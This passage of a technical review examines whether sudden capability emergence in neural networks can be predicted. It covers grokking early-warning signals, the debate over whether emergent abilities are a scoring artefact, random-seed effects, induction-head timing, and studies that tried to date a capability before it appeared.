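|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe ratio β/β_c (Yang) | Modular addition | About 1,200 to 147,000 | Crossed in all 3 runs that had not generalised | Yes, derived from theory |
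| Commutator defect (Xu) | Modular arithmetic | 600 to 1,600 at a learning rate of 0.001 | No rate; also rises in tasks that never grok | Unclear |
| Commutator defect (Xu) | SCAN and Dyck | 200 to 112,000 | No rate | Yes, from the first study |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Modular arithmetic | 1,020 on average | No rate; also collapses in networks that never grok | No, estimated for each task |
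| Error of a linear fit (Wang and colleagues) | Modular addition | 1,068 (median) | 6 of 12 runs | Yes, by rule of thumb |

Lead time alone is a poor way to compare these measures, because an alarm that always went off at step 1 would have the longest lead time but be useless for prediction.

It is more useful to compare the alarm with a forecast based only on earlier runs of the same kind. In Wang and colleagues' main set, the runs with weight decay 1 reached 99 percent test accuracy at step 3,398 on average, give or take 361 steps. Anyone who knew this could predict the timing of the next such run quite well without measuring anything inside the network. The alarm is much less precise, because even its median lead has a confidence interval of 142 to 2,426 steps. Early warnings would be most valuable on a new task with no earlier runs, but such a task would also offer the least evidence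 for choosing a threshold.

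## How sudden, and how random, are new capabilities in language models?

The way researchers score a language model can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Some skills do appear abruptly even on finer measures, but the timing can depend on the training run's random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. Researchers first debated this by comparing fully trained models of different sizes.

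### The dispute over model size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that large models had and small ones lacked. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion weights. On a test of word meaning in context, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

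They also saw that the evidence might be flawed, because many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer, which can hide steady progress. On six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, larger models gave the correct answer a higher probability even at sizes where their scores stayed near chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this flaw as a general explanation for sudden emergence in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. The table shows the effect for ten-token answers.

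| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

If answers are ten tokens long and token errors are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the share of fully correct answers from 0.11 to 0.60. A model that gets half of its tokens right would probably score zero on a test of 100 such questions.

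Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers. On BIG-Bench, two all-or-nothing scores accounted for over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues directly checked whether the jumps vanish under another score for only some models and tasks, so the BIG-Bench figure does not show that all of them would.

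Later work found cases that the explanation does not cover. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-English translation, on which performance remains unpredictable even when the scoring changes. It also criticises the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide what counts as a jump, because a set of four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would fall well below it.

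*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two large sets of exam questions during training. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the squared error of the probabilities all began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level. This is evidence of a real starting point, though improvement after that point can still be slow. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of sudden emergence but not all, and that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures within single training runs.

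The choice of score also matters for forecasts of training. If accuracy per token rises gradually, a model gets half of its ten-token answers fully right only when that accuracy reaches 93 percent. An onset analysis could therefore correctly predict when accuracy per token will pass 50 percent, but that date could be much too early for a test that counts only fully correct answers.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

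Most comparisons of model sizes use one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds at each size. In one task, models that had learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits were tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds per size, the models at many sizes fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

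As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose failed runs score 5 percent, successful runs score 90 percent, and the chance of success is 30 percent for a small model and 60 percent for a larger one. The average score then rises from about 31 to 56 percent. But someone who trains one model of each size has a 42 percent chance of seeing the score jump from 5 to 90 percent, a 12 percent chance of seeing it fall from 90 to 5 percent, and a 46 percent chance of seeing no change.

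Size still had a more abrupt effect. No model with one or two layers did well on the longer sums, while some with three layers did. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum, so a researcher with one run per size could easily overestimate how large a model has to be.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the largest loss on any single token of the answer. This loss changes continuously with the model's probabilities, so the clusters were not an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring.

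Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, randomised their final attention layer and output layer, and continued training them. They trained on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using 80 random seeds for each mixture.

| Model | Share of MMLU in training | Result over 80 seeds |
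|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Most near 0% |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | All around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing among four options gives 25 percent, so the clusters differ mainly in whether a model has learned to answer in the required format. That is a modest skill, and the models had already learned most of what they knew before the experiment began. But the result shows that the seed can still matter in a pretrained model. The loss on ordinary training text, by contrast, formed a single smooth cluster over the same 80 seeds.

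In another experiment, the random seed determined which rule a model learned. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule, "move the first auxiliary verb". Most six-layer models applied the correct rule to every new sentence, but some applied the simpler rule every time. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent and followed neither rule consistently.

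These experiments compare models at the end of training. A failed run might have settled on a different solution, as in the grammar task, or it might have succeeded with more time. Telling the two apart requires measuring runs throughout training.

### The same skill at different times

Baherwani and colleagues tested Pythia models of 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights, with ten seeds at each size and 154 saved checkpoints per model. They used one prompt for each skill. Since they could test only saved checkpoints, they estimated the point of emergence as the midpoint between the first checkpoint that predicted the correct token and the one before it.

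Baherwani and colleagues gave models a prompt containing a string of tokens followed by a copy missing its last token, which the models had to supply. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to do this, while some smaller models never did. The models that succeeded did so at widely different training steps, and larger models learned earlier on average. The same general trend held for three other skills: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something.

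Ten seeds give only a rough idea of how reliably models of a given size succeed. If a tenth of all runs failed, ten successes in a row would still happen about 35 percent of the time.

The correct token's probability jumped from one checkpoint to the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring alone cannot explain the jump. But the growth inside the network may still have been gradual. Suppose the logarithm of the odds of the correct token rises by 0.01 per step throughout. The probability then takes about 920 steps to climb from one in a million to 1 percent, which looks flat on an ordinary plot, and another 920 to climb from 1 to 99 percent. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the second climb could look like a single jump. Plotting the log-odds would better test whether something had been growing steadily beforehand.

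Baherwani and colleagues transplanted later attention patterns into the earlier checkpoint, first one head at a time. To recover most of the missing performance, they had to transplant the 16 most effective heads together. The earlier model could therefore already use the right attention patterns when given them, but several heads had to change at once. Copying a string, for instance, needed one head to attend to the previous token and another to attend to the token to be copied.

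Different prompts for the same skill partly relied on different heads. In the same 410-million-weight model, the sets of 16 heads for two copying prompts shared 6 heads on average, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. The prompts also started to work at different times, so a test that averages over many prompts should show a more gradual rise than any single prompt.

Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation in timing to the starting weights, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of those weights. The ten-seed Pythia runs, which come from *PolyPythias* (2025), also differed in the order of their training data. *PolyPythias* reports that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Runs with similar averages can still differ widely on a single prompt, just as the Qwen models had similar losses on ordinary text but very different exam scores.

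### Why some attention patterns are hard to find

Baherwani and colleagues also designed tasks for which they knew the required attention pattern in advance, because nobody knows this for sentences. In one task, the model reads a row of random bits and has to produce a second row, where each bit is the parity of a fixed set of bits in the first. The model must discover which bits belong to each set, as in the sparse parity task, but it has many sets to find.

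With 16 input bits and sets of three, a one-layer transformer learned the output bits in separate jumps. In one jump, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from nearly uniform attention to attending to the correct bits. The order and timing in which it learned the output bits varied between seeds.

The next table shows which versions of the task the transformers learned within 10,000 steps and how many sets each output bit could depend on.

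| Input bits | Bits in each set | Possible sets | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 70 | Yes |
| 16 | 3 | 560 | Yes |
| 16 | 8 | 12,870 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | 1 | 32 | Yes |
| 32 | 3 | 4,960 | No progress |
| 32 | 16 | About 600 million | No progress |
| 32 | 32 | 1 | Yes |

Difficulty roughly increases with the number of possible sets, which would explain why sets containing about half the bits are the hardest to learn. The relationship can only be rough because gradient descent does not try sets one at a time. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the heads towards the correct bits, the model learned the task almost immediately, even with 16 input bits and sets of eight.

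A longer input can create a plateau even when the pattern is simple. In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before it. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. Longer rows produced longer plateaus, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Nudging attention towards the right three cells cut the plateau to about 100 steps for every row length. The number of possible rules had little effect on the plateau, so the model seems to have spent most of the time finding the relevant cells.

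More attention heads led to a lower final loss in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, so more heads make an early success more likely. In linear self-attention, the head with the largest starting weights outgrows the rest. Random starting weights may similarly determine which heads learn a pattern in these tasks, but this is an inference, because Baherwani and colleagues did not measure whether those heads had started with an advantage.

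### Induction heads

The best-known example of abrupt learning in language models is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. It usually works with a head in an earlier layer that attends from each token to the one before it. The induction head can then attend to a token that came after A and copy it.

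Induction heads form within a short window early in training, and models become much better at predicting repeated passages at the same time. Olsson and colleagues found no scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay at that point that might have triggered the transition. The transition developed in the same way when they trained some small models on different text. The models also became worse at predicting the next token when it differed from what had followed the current token earlier in the text.

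The timing of induction heads is far more regular than that of the copying skill in Baherwani's study. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of sequences per training step) and the context size C (the number of tokens per sequence). They fitted a formula for the number of steps before induction heads start to form:

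steps = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23 percent, but training then uses 55 percent more text. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three seeds, and the timing hardly varied between seeds.

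The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed timings, but because the timings covered such a wide range, individual predictions could still be considerably wrong. For Pythia models, which train on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula predicts that induction will appear at about 0.8 billion tokens. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) examined five Pythia models of three sizes and found almost no induction at 1.07 billion tokens. All five had it at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion.

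Aoyama and colleagues obtained the exponents by fitting finished runs, not by deriving them from a growth rate. Gradient flow follows the average gradient, so it would predict the same waiting time for every batch size. Some of their results are hard to reconcile with simple exponential growth, in which a higher growth rate shortens both the wait and the rise. When more of the training text contained repeated word pairs, induction heads grew faster once they started but did not start significantly earlier. This evidence is weak because the starting times did shift slightly in the expected direction.

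The data can also prevent induction heads from forming. In 60 models trained on artificial text, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often tokens recurred and how often a recurring token was followed by the same token as before. When the following token was the same only 10 percent of the time, induction heads never formed, however often tokens recurred. When it was the same at least 30 percent of the time, they formed even if only a tenth of the tokens were recurrences.

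Other studies have traced the transition to a few parts of the network. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) used a classification task and found three interacting subcircuits that largely determine the transition's timing. Adding classes delayed the whole transition because it made matching an item with its earlier occurrence harder to learn, but it did not make copying harder. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a minimal transformer to 19 quantities and found that three of them made up the induction head. When only those three could change, the head formed at least as quickly as when all 19 could. An onset analysis is much easier with three quantities than with a whole network, but this simplification has so far worked only in a minimal model on an artificial task.

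### What the seed means for a forecast

If the timing of a skill depends on the random seed, a theory can correctly predict the distribution of times over many runs without predicting the time in any one of them. The width of that distribution depends on the growth law, because quadratic growth magnifies differences in starting size. Suppose a component becomes visible when its size reaches 1, and its starting size is the absolute value of a Gaussian random number with standard deviation 0.001. The table gives the range of times that contains the middle 90 percent of runs, for a single component and for the fastest of 16 that grow independently.

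| Growth | Components | Early run | Late run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = x | 1 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| dx/dt = x | 16 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| dx/dt = x² | 1 | 509 | 15,900 | 31 |
| dx/dt = x² | 16 | 338 | 729 | 2.2 |

In this calculation, adding components makes a skill appear earlier and narrows the range of times at which it appears. Consistent with this, larger Pythia models, which have more attention heads, acquired skills earlier and more reliably. But they also differ from smaller models in many other ways, and nobody has measured the growth law of these skills.

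If the starting weights determine when a capability appears, a forecaster with a good enough theory could calculate the timing before training begins. If the order of the data matters too, the forecaster also needs to know that order or update the forecast during training. Dong proposes a less predictable mechanism, in which the last missing parts of a circuit have to form together through a rare random event. In the simplest version, the chance of this event is the same at every step, so a long wait does not mean that it is near. Within the middle 90 percent of waiting times, the longest would then be 58 times the shortest.

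Howe found much less variation than that among 30 small transformers trained with identical settings on an artificial language. All of them acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a ratio of 1.31. If induction depended on a single rare event that was equally likely at every step, the times would almost never be this similar. They could still be this similar if a long, predictable build-up were followed by a short random wait. Other skills may behave differently, since the copying skill in the Pythia models varied far more.

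Researchers could separate these explanations by training several models from the same starting weights on differently ordered data, and several from different starting weights on data in the same order. In the sparse parity experiments of Barak and colleagues, runs that shared their starting weights finished learning at similar times even though they saw different examples. If language models behaved the same way, the starting weights would already determine much of what now looks like chance, and an onset analysis could in principle use them.

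## Have early signals dated a language-model capability before it appeared?

At least one researcher has dated a language-model skill before it appeared. Dong predicted when six models would acquire induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage, with a median error of 5 percent. The method works for one well-understood skill, and it produces a forecast when a model is already about four fifths of the way to acquiring that skill. Signals meant to work for any skill have done much worse.

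A fair test of such a forecast fixes the signal and its threshold in advance and uses new training runs. The skill should fail to appear in some of those runs, because otherwise no false alarm can occur. The forecast should also beat simple guesses that need no measurement inside the network, such as that multiplication takes longer to learn than copying, or that the next model will learn a skill at about the same step as the last one.

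An onset analysis would derive the date a capability appears from a growth rate. Yang used such an analysis to derive a threshold for grokking, but not its date. The language-model studies use other methods. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, compared five existing measures to see which tend to change before a skill appears. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used a quantity from Bayesian statistics. Dong derived the form of the forecast from a theory of rare events and fitted its one constant to earlier models.

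### Five signals and 120 cases

Billa trained five transformers, with 405,000 to 85 million weights, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. A model counted as having learned a task at a given level once its accuracy stayed above 10 percent for five checkpoints in a row, which happened in all 120 combinations of task, level and model. Billa estimates that these amount to only about 40 independent cases, because levels of the same task behave alike, as do models of similar size.

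Four tasks (copying, reversing, comparing numbers and parity) were easy, and the models usually learned them within the first 1,000 steps. Addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication were hard and mostly took thousands of steps. The division is less clear than it looks, because 10 percent is a low threshold for some tasks. The answer to a parity question is always "odd" or "even", so a model that has learned only the format scores about 50 percent by guessing. This may be why parity seemed to emerge within 800 steps in 14 of 15 cases. (It does not explain the remaining case, in which the smallest model needed 19,000 steps for strings of eight bits.)

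The best-performing measure was the effective rank of a model's internal states on a given task. Like the spectral entropy in the grokking studies, it describes how evenly the states spread over the available directions. It equals 4 if they spread evenly over four directions and 1 if they all lie along one.

Billa tested whether each measure changed before or after accuracy by shifting the changes in one against the changes in the other until they matched best. A measure counted as a precursor if it changed first at the best match and the absolute correlation was above 0.3.

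| Measure | How often it changed first |
|---|---|
| Effective rank, hard tasks, two smallest models | 100% |
| Effective rank, hard tasks, next two models | 75% |
| Spread of the gradients of single examples | About 62% |
| Spread of the gradients of batches | About 50% |
| Largest curvatures of the Hessian | 17% |
| Local learning coefficient | 0 of 24 |

These percentages are based on few cases, as 75 percent means three of the four hard tasks. For the model with 25 million weights, Billa also gives an overall rate of 25 percent, or two of eight tasks, which contradicts the count of three among the hard tasks alone. The Hessian's 17 percent is not directly comparable, because it apparently comes from Pythia language models rather than the eight tasks.

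The rates also do not measure forecasting success, because the best match between two curves is known only after accuracy has risen. Every model learned every level, so the experiment could not produce a false alarm. The effective rank fell sharply in the first 200 steps for all eight tasks, including those that took another 40,000 steps to learn, so a fall in rank does not by itself mean that the model will soon learn a skill.

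### Predicting which task comes next

Billa also tested whether the lowest effective rank each task reaches early in training predicts the order in which the model learns the tasks. Guessing would order a pair of tasks correctly half the time.

| Pair of tasks | Correct order |
|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | 88% |
| Both hard | 78% |
| Both easy | 27% |
| Order differs between model sizes | 26% |

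Anyone who knows the tasks could separate most of these pairs without measuring anything, so the 88 percent is not impressive. The pairs in the last row are a harder test. At the highest difficulty, for example, the smallest model learned addition (step 12,000) before modular arithmetic (step 16,000), but the 25-million-weight model learned modular arithmetic (step 5,300) before addition (step 10,000). A forecaster relying on effective rank would have gotten three quarters of such reversals wrong.

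A forecaster could do better on the same data by simply guessing that the 85-million-weight model will learn each level of the four hard tasks at the same step as the 25-million-weight model did. According to Billa's full list of dates, this guess would never be more than 25 percent late, would have a median error of about 18 percent, and would put the four tasks in the right order at every difficulty level. A new signal would have to improve on this guess to be useful wherever a smaller model of the same kind already exists.

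The signals for single tasks did not carry over to language models trained on ordinary text. Billa measured effective rank in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights, using seven sets of prompts for skills such as grammar, arithmetic and factual recall. The early fall in rank appeared again, but in the smallest model the rank changed after the skill appeared, and in the middle one the results were mixed. In the largest, the rank for arithmetic prompts showed no unusual change around step 65,000, when the model's arithmetic was known to improve abruptly.

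Billa attributes the failure to the training data. In the eight-task experiment, the test questions came from the same source as the training examples, so learning a task directly changed the states that the rank describes. Pythia's training text is not divided by skill. Small test sets, some with as few as 16 prompts, may also have contributed.

### The local learning coefficient

The measure that never came first in Billa's experiment has the strongest theory behind it. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly the region of good weights around a minimum shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

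V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The table shows three losses that depend on two weights, x and y.

| Loss near the minimum | Size of the region | λ |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | Proportional to ε | 1 |
| x² | Proportional to ε^½ | ½ |
| x⁴ | Proportional to ε^¼ | ¼ |

Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the region 10,000-fold in the first row but only tenfold in the last. A low λ therefore means that the weights can vary a lot without harming the network. The Hessian does not fully capture this, because for the loss x⁴ both of its eigenvalues are zero at the minimum, as they would be if neither weight affected the loss.

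Bayesian theory suggests why λ might change when a network acquires a skill. With n training examples, a Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the loss. If one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another's but a λ 10 higher, the learner favours the simpler solution up to about 9,100 examples, then switches abruptly to the more accurate one. The switch is between two finished solutions, and calculating when it happens requires knowing both. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the general link between this process and ordinary training is still unclear.

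Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. Their method adds noise to the weights, pulls them back towards their current values, and records how much the loss rises on average. One transformer was a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided its training into five stages at the points where λ briefly stopped changing:

- In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which.
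- In the second, it learned common longer phrases.
- In the third, it formed heads that attend to the previous token.
- In the fourth, it formed induction heads.

They do not identify a new skill for the last stage in the same way. The other transformer, which learned regression from examples in its input, also went through stages that mostly matched changes in its behaviour. Training with other seeds gave similar stages.

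Hoogland and colleagues report that λ and behaviour change at the same time. They found the boundaries by smoothing the finished curve, so a forecaster could not have placed them during training. Billa cites their work as showing that λ changes before behaviour and contrasts it with the eight-task result, but the two results disagree less than this contrast implies.

Billa's models learned eight tasks at once, so λ could change because of any of them. Whether a change in λ counts as early may also depend on which behaviour the analyst chooses. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the third stage came before induction heads, so a change in λ at the start of that stage would count as early for induction but not for attention to the previous token. Billa's checkpoints were also 100 to 500 steps apart while the smallest model was learning, so if λ changed before the capability appeared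 but by fewer steps than that, the two would have looked simultaneous.

### Dong's rate equation

A circuit is the set of attention heads that together produce a skill. Dong compares the rare event that completes it to the way a crystal starts to form in a liquid, and gives the rate at which a circuit forms as

J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D.

- N is the number of places in the network where the circuit could still form.
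- ν is how often training in effect tries out a combination.
- σ(c) depends on c, the share of the training data that calls for the skill.
- K is the number of parts that have to fall into place together, and β is the cost of each.
- D is the rate at which circuits fall apart.

The exponential term makes large circuits slow to form. In a synthetic parity task, adding one part made the wait over 11 times as long. K has a similar effect to the leap, the number of new inputs a network must find at once. In both cases, parts already in place should not add to the wait.

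Dong tested this by building some parts of a circuit first and timing how long the rest took to form. When three parts were missing, circuits of three, four and five parts took a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps to complete. The similar times support the theory, but the uncertainty range for each median includes everything from 1,275 to 8,050 steps, so the experiment could have missed a large difference.

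The theory of rare events also assumes that, before the network succeeds, it moves through its possible states so thoroughly that no trace of its earlier path remains. The chance of success is the same at every step only if this holds, and Dong acknowledges being unable to prove it for transformers. In small transformers trained with 60 seeds per setting, waiting times came close to the pattern expected from a constant chance of success on hard tasks, but were almost identical across runs on easy ones. Dong notes that this result is consistent with the assumption but does not prove it.

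### Dating induction from its precursor

Of the two heads that induction needs, the one that attends to the previous token is useful on its own and forms earlier. According to the theory, the average time to form the whole circuit is a fixed multiple of the average time to form the first part, and for a circuit of K parts this multiple is

C = e^(β(K−1)).

Dong measured C in five Pythia models and obtained 1.241, which corresponds to a β of about 0.22. A model whose previous-token attention reaches the halfway mark at step 800 should therefore acquire induction at about step 993.

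Dong then applied the same constant to six other Pythia models. All six dates fell within 25 percent of the prediction, a limit Dong had set beforehand, and the median error was 5 percent. Another version used only one reading of previous-token attention, taken at step 512, when none of the models could yet do induction. Its median error was 12.8 percent.

This meets the first two conditions for a fair test, since the signal, the constant and the limit were set before Dong measured the new models. However, the new models were similar to the old ones. Five of the six were versions of Pythia trained on the same text with the duplicates removed. All six acquired induction, so again a false alarm was not possible.

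The 25 percent limit was also generous. Predicting that induction would arrive at the same moment as its precursor would have given a date about 19 percent too early for a typical model, which is still within the limit. The 5 percent error is better, but it is measured against the whole time from the start of training to induction. Only about a fifth of that time is left when the precursor reaches the halfway mark, so the error is roughly a quarter of the remaining wait.

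The spacing of the checkpoints also limits the precision. In the Pythia models that Howe examined, induction appeared between the neighbouring public checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000. If Dong's models developed the same way, their dates are estimates from the checkpoints on either side, and nobody can check them to within 5 percent. Other ways of setting the threshold and estimating the date gave median errors between 4.4 and 13.0 percent.

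Dong also reports a ratio of 1.244 for OLMo-1B, a model from a different family with different training data. This would be the best evidence that the constant is general, but it may be based on very few checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues decided against using OLMo because its earliest checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, by which time induction heads have probably formed.

Dong also made forecasts from 200 randomly chosen heads, which were off by 42.5 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for the precursor. This shows that previous-token attention contains information about the date, but random heads are a weak baseline. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives a date before training begins, and the date is the same for all Pythia models because they share a batch size and context size. A precursor is worth measuring only if it forecasts more accurately than this formula or than the date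 from the most similar model already trained.

The forecast's accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the rare-event theory. If induction and its precursor each depended on an independent event with a constant chance per step, half of the models would miss the predicted ratio by more than a factor of three. The actual errors were a few percent, which suggests a steady build-up instead, as do the similar learning times in Howe's small transformers. The small value of β also fits a steady build-up, because it means that a second part adds only about a quarter to the wait. Dong accepts that real circuits do not form by blind search, and found in synthetic tasks that successive stages speed up or slow down together from seed to seed. An onset analysis might still explain the ratio, but Dong did not derive it from growth rates.

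### A minimum share of the data

Dong's theory also predicts that a circuit cannot form at all if too little of the data calls for it. Let φ be how complete the circuit is, from 0 to 1. An incomplete circuit earns almost nothing, so the push from the data fades faster than φ as φ approaches zero. Other skills that use the same heads pull φ back in proportion to φ. For a circuit of two parts, an equation with these properties is

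dφ/dt = cφ^1.5(1 − φ) − 0.1φ,

where the value 0.1 puts the minimum share close to the one that Dong measured.

| Share of data, c | Growth rate near φ = 0 | φ must exceed | φ then settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.1 | Cannot form | – |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The linear growth rate is negative in every row, so an onset analysis of the network without the circuit would give the same result whether or not the circuit could form. As in the earlier jump-like case, φ grows only if it starts above a threshold, and here noise has to raise it that high. A larger share of relevant data lowers the threshold.

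To test the prediction, Dong continued training a Pythia model with 70 million weights on plain text mixed with repeated passages. Induction formed in none of the 12 runs where repeated passages made up 26 percent of the mix or less. At 28 percent, it formed in four of five runs. In a separate experiment, Dong switched models from plain text to a mix richer in repeated passages at a chosen step, and induction followed in all ten runs. Using eight times as much text per step did not help when the share of repeated passages was 20 percent.

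The study comes closest to counting failures as well as successes in these runs, which show that the data mix causes the skill to appear. The minimum of about 27 percent does not apply to ordinary pretraining, though, because Pythia models learn induction from text without added repeated passages. Dong notes that the experiments used far fewer tokens per step than pretraining does, and claims only that a minimum exists, not that its value is general.

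The date also depends on what the model learned before the switch. The next table shows how long the 70-million-parameter model took to acquire induction after training on different amounts of plain text.

| Steps on plain text first | Further steps until induction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 |
| 600 | 1,108 |
| 1,200 | 1,115 |
| 3,600 | None within 4,400 |

Dong found that the heads had meanwhile settled into other patterns. Resetting only the weights that control where heads attend restored the ability to learn induction in all six models tested, but resetting the weights that control what they copy did not restore it in any of them. Loss on ordinary text fell smoothly throughout, so tracking it would not have revealed that the model was losing this ability.

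Previous-token attention, the precursor to induction, kept growing while the models trained on plain text, but induction did not follow. A forecaster who tracked only this attention could have expected induction to appear even as the models were becoming unable to learn it. A reliable forecast would also have to account for the data mix and the number of free attention heads.

### Why it helps to know the circuit

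A specific precursor can predict when a skill will appear where a generic measure fails, because the precursor is part of the skill. The effective rank of a language model's states reflects everything the model is learning at the time, whereas previous-token attention is a necessary part of induction and appears before it. Dong tested how necessary such parts are by disabling single attention heads in Pythia models across seven skills. Where a skill depended on at least two heads, disabling one of them left a median of 17 percent of the performance, while disabling a random head left all of it.

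This advantage depends on earlier research, since Dong knew about the previous-token head because others had already worked out the induction circuit. For other skills, Dong offers an automatic search that disables heads one at a time, and it recovered known circuits in 10 of 11 cases. But the search requires a model that has just acquired the skill, so it could help forecast the same skill in a later model but not a skill that no model has yet shown.

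Someone who knows the task may still be wrong about which circuit the model will learn. In one of Dong's synthetic tasks, the model had to add up the last K tokens, and the sum became the next token. When two such sums occur in a row, the model can get the second by doubling the latest token and subtracting the token that just dropped out of the sum. This shortcut has two parts however large K is. With K = 2, the models learned the intended sum in about 300 steps, but with K = 3 or more they learned the shortcut. For K = 6, extrapolating from the intended solution predicted emergence near step 300,000, but the models reached the accuracy threshold at step 962.

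Dong presents the dating test as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues' claim that skills emerge at random times, but both results can be true. The random seed may largely determine when a precursor forms, and the skill may then follow after a predictable interval. In that case, a forecast made during training could work even if one made before training could not.

Induction is also far removed from most of the abilities that people would want to forecast. Dong tested one task that builds on induction, working out the meaning of new labels from a few examples. Models with 410 million and 1 billion weights learned it at around step 3,900, after roughly five times as many steps as induction took. A model with 160 million weights took about 12,400 steps, and one with 70 million never learned it. Dong did not forecast these dates.

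### Small models and single authors

The evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. Dong tested models of up to 1.4 billion weights and Billa up to 2.8 billion. For the largest model, Billa used only 17 checkpoints from the middle of training. Only the formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues extends further, to 7 billion weights.

Larger models may be harder to forecast because they tend to spread a skill over several interchangeable heads. Dong could disable any single head in fully trained Pythia models with 410 million or 1 billion weights without destroying their ability to copy. A search for necessary parts finds nothing at that stage, so researchers have to run it on checkpoints from soon after the skill appears, which developers would need to have saved.

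None of these studies made a forecast for fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant or a specialist. Billa suggests that signals for single tasks might return in fine-tuning because it often has clear task boundaries. Dong's switches of the data mix are the closest to fine-tuning, but they concern induction, which developers would expect a model to have long before then.

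Dong and Billa are both independent researchers, and each published a single-author preprint. Replication by others would therefore add a good deal of confidence, and it need not take much computing. Billa's study took about 209 hours on one consumer graphics card. The most useful replication of Dong's forecast would save checkpoints every few steps around the predicted date and include models trained on too little repeated text to learn induction.
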